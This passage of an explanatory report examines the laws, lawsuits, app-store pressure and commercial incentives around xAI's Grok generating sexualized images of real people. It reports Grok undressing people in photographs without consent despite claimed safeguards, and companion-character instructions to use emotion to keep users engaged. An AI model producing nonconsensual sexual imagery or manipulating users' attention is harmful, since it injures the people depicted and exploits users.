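| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms that host users' content | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make, share or solicit intimate forgeries | Passed by the Senate by late January 2026 |
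| Minnesota's nudification law | Companies that let users create the images | On hold since 2 October 2026 |

The federal Take It Down Act covers real intimate images as well as convincing "digital forgeries", which the DEFIANCE Act also covers. Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult and up to three if it depicts a minor. In cases involving adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm.

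Under the removal duty, a platform must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from the depicted person or someone acting on their behalf, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek penalties from a platform that ignores requests.

The Act's removal duty is an improvement for someone like Doe, who says X refused to remove her picture. But it started more than four months after the wave of Grok images, and it applies only to intimate images. The Act's definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, so an ordinary bikini picture is unlikely to qualify.

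The Take It Down Act puts little pressure on the company that makes the generating tool. Creating a picture is not an offence if nobody publishes it or threatens to. The removal duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, which describes X much better than standalone Grok. In theory, prosecutors could charge a company over pictures posted by its own chatbot's account, but they would have to prove that the company knowingly published them, which is difficult when software posts them automatically. The FTC's older power over unfair business practices might cover the design of an image tool, but the Act doesn't define a safe design.

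St. Clair said in early January that she was considering a lawsuit under the Take It Down Act, but that law gives depicted people no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, first introduced after the Taylor Swift images of 2024, would create one. The Senate had passed it unanimously by late January 2026, according to Hendrix, but it still needed a vote in the House of Representatives. Even if it becomes law, it may do little to change image tools, because the 2024 text targeted individuals rather than toolmakers.

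State authorities already have broader powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law. Nine days later, 35 state attorneys general called on the company to stop letting Grok generate sexual deepfakes. Their letter wasn't binding, but attorneys general can generally sue under their own states' consumer laws, so xAI faced possible lawsuits in much of the country. The letter came after X's main restrictions, so it can't have caused them. Bonta announced his investigation on the same day as the restrictions, which left very little time for it to influence them.

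### Minnesota's attempt to regulate the tool

Minnesota's law on intimate deepfakes, unlike most other states' laws, makes companies liable for letting users create the images. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 across both chambers, and it was enacted on 7 May. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and depicted people can sue for damages, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

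xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts free speech on the basis of content and covers far too much. The state replied that it was protecting people from abuse. US District Judge Donovan Frank refused twice to block the law, on 31 July and 4 September.

Frank relied heavily on xAI's delay. The company had waited nearly three months after the law passed, and he thought one that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

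On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the region issued a one-sentence order putting the law on hold while xAI appeals. The order gave no reasons, so nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges were concerned about parody, the law's long list of intimate body parts, or something else. But judges considering such a request normally ask whether the appeal is likely to succeed, so they may well have seen merit in xAI's case.

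xAI also told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. If so, one might expect the law to cost xAI little. The company can fairly answer that no filter is perfect, and that a law which counts the inner thigh as intimate covers many pictures its filters are not meant to stop. A narrower law might be easier to defend. Congress has so far left the toolmaker largely alone, so a final defeat for Minnesota would discourage other states from filling that gap.

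### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February with support from a victims' fund. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual images in which Grok undresses people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The court also prohibited child sexual abuse material and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok remained in breach. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) calls the ruling the first of its kind in Europe against an AI image generator.

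The order covers people who are "partially or wholly stripped naked", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). It could therefore cover a sexualized bikini picture made from a clothed photograph, which the EU's new ban on nudification systems probably does not cover.

The companies said they shared the foundation's aims and had already solved the problem. In a letter of 6 March, their lawyers wrote that strict safeguards for pictures of real people had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. But a week after 20 January, Grok was still fulfilling most of the Reuters reporters' requests. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him in a sexualized context, and Grok didn't check whether he had consented.

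The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) identifies other weaknesses in the defence. The companies claimed that Grok could no longer make child sexual abuse material, but also said that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They did not explain why their January measures seemed to cover Grok inside X and on the website but not in the standalone app.

The order came from summary proceedings, in which a judge makes a quick provisional decision. The companies had not shown that their measures worked, and Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about them, which was enough for the order. One successful video doesn't show how often the safeguards failed, and a company can reasonably say that no filter is perfect. A full trial could require more evidence from both sides.

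The court rejected the argument that only users are responsible, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the party that can prevent unlawful pictures, regardless of the user's liability. For pictures that undress real people, the court relied on the GDPR, because making them involves processing the person's data.

Dutch procedure also spared depicted people most of the burden of suing. A foundation can sue to protect the interests of others, and the court applied lighter requirements because Offlimits wasn't claiming damages. Offlimits didn't have to name any of the people it was protecting, but none of them received compensation.

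Reports disagree about whether the order applies worldwide. According to Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026), the judge declined to impose the worldwide ban Offlimits had requested. Offlimits (2026) says Grok can no longer offer the function anywhere, because it doesn't check where the people in photographs live. Both can be right, because the order protects only people living in the Netherlands, but users in other countries can upload photographs of them. Unless xAI can identify Dutch residents in pictures, it has to block such edits everywhere to be sure of complying. That would also close the gap left by X's geoblock.

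If xAI disobeys, it owes €100,000 a day, up to a limit of €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. That limit is a twelfth of the fine that the European Commission imposed on X in December 2025 for unrelated breaches, so a company determined to keep the feature could afford to pay. Losing Grok's place on X would probably harm xAI more than the penalty would.

### Whether a court has forced xAI to change Grok

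The Amsterdam court ordered a product change, but no public evidence shows that its order caused one. xAI widened its paywall for Grok Imagine around 19 March, a week before the ruling. Researchers told WIRED in June that newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, but several regulators were also pressing xAI by then. The best evidence would be the letter that the court required the companies to send Offlimits explaining how they had complied, but it has not become public. No penalty payment has become public either. Offlimits was certain that xAI would appeal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*, but no appeal has been reported.

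The lawsuit may have had more effect before the ruling than after it. On 9 March, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for the exact requests, accounts and results from its tests so that xAI could investigate and add safeguards where necessary. Offlimits sent examples two days later, the day before a court hearing. Its director, Robbert Hoving, objected that the public shouldn't have to be test subjects for a company that ought to look for risks before launch. His criticism is fair, but the exchange gave xAI specific failures to fix. xAI later told the Canadian regulator that it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing, but didn't say whether the Dutch examples had contributed to the change.

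## Commercial pressures: usage, app stores, advertisers and investors

Losing users, advertisers or its place in an app store could cost xAI far more than the Amsterdam court's penalty, which was capped at €10 million. In January 2026, downloads of Grok rose at the height of the scandal, but Apple privately threatened to remove the app.

### Downloads rose with the scandal

Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to estimates by the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps to the top ten. Big Technology reports that daily downloads increased from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, and that Grok's market share grew from 12.0 per cent in December to 15.2 per cent in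 January.

Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in the App Store "in one country after another" and said heavy use was slowing its replies. The New York Times (2026) noted that X's head of product did not mention the images in a post announcing record engagement.

These figures don't show how many people came to undress someone in a photo. Musk was promoting a new model at the time, and the news coverage must have made many people curious. X's restriction of 9 January may also have added to the surge by sending non-paying users to the free standalone app, but the surge had already begun.

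Downloads also don't show whether people kept using the app. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the people who joined in January stayed.

Big Technology also reports an estimate by the data firm Apptopia that 82 per cent of Grok's weekly users over six months were male, compared with about half of ChatGPT's. Most of the people in Grok's sexualized pictures were women. The customers xAI was most likely to hear complaints from were therefore mainly men, who were less likely to be depicted.

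### Sexual content as a way to keep users

In 2025 Musk championed a new measure at xAI called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. During the same push for popularity, xAI loosened its rules on sexual material and released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. Human resources told one team in a note to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit content.

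The account of Musk's motives depends on unnamed sources, but the newspaper also obtained the companions' written instructions, which were to use emotion to hold users' attention for as long as possible. This is good evidence that xAI used sexual content to increase engagement, but not that it wanted users to undress real people in images, since Ani is an invented character.

Still, the measure made the two hard to tell apart, because ten minutes spent altering a colleague's photograph counted the same as ten minutes spent drawing a dragon. David Evan Harris, who left Meta's responsible AI work in 2023, told the newspaper that AI companies in general were under pressure to show growing user numbers and products that people would pay for.

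In March 2026 Musk was still defending a permissive standard. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." Film ratings are a reasonable guide to what adults may watch but not to whom a tool may depict, because the actors in an R-rated film agreed to appear in it.

### What the subscriptions brought in

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, published subscriber numbers when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The table's figures come from its amended prospectus of June 2026 (*S-1/A*). Because of rounding, the parts don't add up exactly to the December total.

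| Paying subscribers | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4.1 million | 4.4 million |
| Grok | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Total | 4.9 million | 6.3 million |

Grok's subscriber count doubled in the quarter of the scandal. But the March figure includes the SuperGrok Lite plan, which is not listed in the December figure, so some of the growth may come from that plan. xAI also widened its paywall in March, which could have brought in subscribers who wanted images of any kind, not just sexualized ones.

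The January paywall on the public account probably earned little. If all 300,000 additional X subscribers had joined on 1 January to make images and paid $8 a month, they would have brought in about $7 million by the end of March. That is less than 1 per cent of the $818 million in revenue that SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, reported for the quarter. The real sum could be higher if people cancelled and others replaced them, or if they chose more expensive plans, but it would have to be many times higher to matter much to a division that lost $2.5 billion that quarter.

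Subscription revenue from X and Grok was $177 million higher than in the same quarter of 2025, but much of that increase must predate the scandal, because subscriptions had been growing throughout 2025. Later figures are even less useful for judging the scandal's effect, because SpaceX had begun selling large amounts of computing capacity to other companies. AI revenue rose 247 per cent in the second quarter, after those sales began, according to Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

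### Two readings of the paywall

When X limited the public account's image features to subscribers, critics said it was making money from abuse. The paywall could also be a way to trace offenders. Paying users normally leave a name and card number on record, which makes them easier for the police to find and makes Musk's warning that users would face consequences somewhat more credible. The fee also discourages people who would only join in on impulse.

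The tracing argument has weaknesses. X could have verified users' identities without charging them every month, and it left free routes open. X may not have the card details of someone who subscribes through an iPhone, because that person pays Apple. Tracing helps the depicted person only if she can persuade the police or a court to obtain the user's name.

The other reading is that X was charging for the harm. Economists often recommend charging polluters, because a factory that pays for each tonne of waste has a reason to produce less. X's flat subscription fee gave existing subscribers no such reason to make fewer pictures, because extra pictures within their allowance cost them nothing. The women pictured received none of the money, which X kept.

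On 14 January, X announced that the public account would refuse to make sexualized edits of real people for paying users too, which weakens the case that it charged for images in order to sell such pictures. X may have charged for images regardless of what they showed, because making them uses a lot of computing power and Musk was complaining of slowdowns. The public evidence doesn't settle which motive was strongest.

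### Apple's private threat

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok from their app stores. On 15 January a coalition of campaigners called Get Grok Gone made a similar demand in letters to both companies, accusing them of profiting from intimate imagery that their own rules prohibited. Apple's rules ban overtly sexual material and require apps that carry users' posts to filter objectionable content. Google's rules ban apps that claim to undress people. Both companies take a share of many subscriptions sold through their stores.

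Apple said little in public, but in April NBC News obtained a letter in which the company told the senators what it had done. 9to5Mac reports that Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, and had told the developers to draw up a plan to improve moderation. Apple rejected their first update of Grok because the changes did not go far enough.

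Apple then concluded that the X app had largely resolved its problems but that standalone Grok had not, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026). Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, but approved a later version after further changes. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes one fewer rejection, so it's unclear whether Grok passed on its second or third attempt.

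Apple was answering senators who had accused it of doing too little, so it had a reason to present itself as active. But its version of events fits the independent evidence well, including journalists' tests in January, which also found that standalone Grok lagged behind the public Grok account.

Apple's threat to remove the app put pressure on xAI over a product whose image generation Ofcom had said it could not investigate. Apple could refuse an update without proving that any picture was illegal, and removal would have stopped new iPhone users almost everywhere from installing the app. Apple also told xAI that a particular fix was inadequate and got another one, which few of the authorities managed to do.

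However, Apple's standard for approving Grok and the date of approval are unknown. If Apple approved it before the end of January, the app may still have been fulfilling most of the requests in the second Reuters test at the time. Apple's secrecy also meant that depicted people didn't know that complaining to Apple could help, and other developers couldn't learn from the rejection.

heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* recalls an older suspicion that the stores are gentler with apps from rich companies. Apple did keep Grok available while it negotiated, and a small nudification app might not have received so many chances. Apple may also have feared a dispute, because Musk had already claimed that major players were colluding against Grok. The letter describes only Apple's conduct and therefore doesn't show whether Google issued a similar warning.

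SpaceX later told investors in its prospectus that breaking the app stores' rules "could result in the suspension or removal" of its apps. That passage doesn't mention that Apple had threatened to remove them five months earlier.

### Advertisers and payment firms

Advertising revenue in SpaceX's AI division was $100 million lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. SpaceX attributed this to an overhaul of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. The explanation is plausible, but SpaceX was about to sell shares, and the total doesn't separate advertisers waiting for the new system from any who left because of the images. SpaceX also warned that features such as "Spicy" mode could provoke an "advertiser backlash".

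Advertisers can leave X quickly because their contracts are usually short and easy to cancel. But many of the brands most worried about offensive content had already cut their spending after Musk bought it in 2022, so those still advertising in January had probably accepted more risk. A boycott also threatens X less now that it belongs to SpaceX. The $100 million was about 2 per cent of the group's revenue for the quarter, most of which came from the satellite internet service Starlink.

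Microsoft and Google face different commercial risks. Microsoft's business customers have to justify their choice of supplier to their staff and clients, so a scandal over one image tool can damage sales of much larger products. An advertiser boycott of Google would be difficult to organise because it has a vast number of advertisers, many of whom would find it hard to do without its search engine. But Google depends heavily on advertising and would have far more revenue at stake if a boycott succeeded.

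Payment firms may have more power over Grok than advertisers do. SpaceX lists the requirements of app stores and payment processors among its contractual obligations in its prospectus, and warns that its less restricted modes could limit its ability to make money "through certain partners". xAI made its image-making business more dependent on those partners when it put the feature behind a subscription. SpaceX doesn't say in the prospectus whether any of them objected to the images.

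### What SpaceX told investors

Despite the scandal, SpaceX bought xAI less than three weeks after X announced its main restrictions, and the later share sale raised $85.7 billion after costs. French prosecutors suspect that the row was meant to raise the companies' value. Rising downloads followed by a successful listing would fit that suspicion, but both could have happened without any plan.

SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that "Spicy" mode and similar features presented "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also reported proposed class actions and investigations, and warned of sanctions "including loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", presumably a reference to the blocks in Southeast Asia.

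Companies list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) rightly cautions that SpaceX did not necessarily expect each outcome. But the prospectus's wording contrasts with the "low" risk rating in xAI's privacy assessment, and people who sue over later images of themselves could cite the prospectus as evidence that the company foresaw the harm.

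The merger may also have given governments more leverage. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country because of alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX reported that case to investors as a risk of doing business abroad. If another government made Starlink's access to its market depend on Grok's behaviour, SpaceX would have much more to lose than xAI had on its own.

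SpaceX had reserved $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, and only some of this could relate to Grok's images, according to WIRED's article on the filing. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary, wrongly attributes the whole reserve to the images. Most of it probably had other causes, since St. Clair did not sue until January.

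In August SpaceX reported $354 million in "probable and reasonably estimable" losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Mike Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) describes disputes over privacy and patents as well as deepfakes, so the fall from $530 million doesn't show that the Grok cases had become less threatening. Even the whole $354 million is less than half a per cent of what the share sale raised.

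In May a group of non-profit organisations warned that xAI's safety record could become a liability for shareholders. Investors' reported complaints, however, were mostly about money. SOC Investment Group objected that SpaceX had said too little about staff leaving xAI and about whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX's shares fell after its first quarterly results in August, and Gerut (2026) attributed the fall to impatience with high spending.

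### Would the market have forced a fix?

There is little commercial evidence that a company will fix such harm without outside pressure. xAI gained users during the worst weeks, and investors later bought SpaceX shares even though the prospectus described the risk. Apple did use its commercial power against Grok, but it says it acted after complaints and press coverage. Without them, Apple might have had no reason to look into Grok.

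Scandals are a biased sample of company conduct, because nobody writes about a developer that notices before launch that its tool undresses people and fixes it. xAI's conduct therefore can't establish how often companies prevent such harm on their own. This is a weak defense of xAI, though, because the press had described the fault seven months before the December wave.

The companies could answer several of the remaining questions from their internal records. xAI could compare the January newcomers' image requests with those of earlier users, and check how many cancelled after it tightened the filters. X's sales staff presumably know why particular advertisers left or stayed. Apple could publish the dates of its warnings and the tests it used. Some of this may emerge if the American lawsuits reach the stage where each side must hand over documents.
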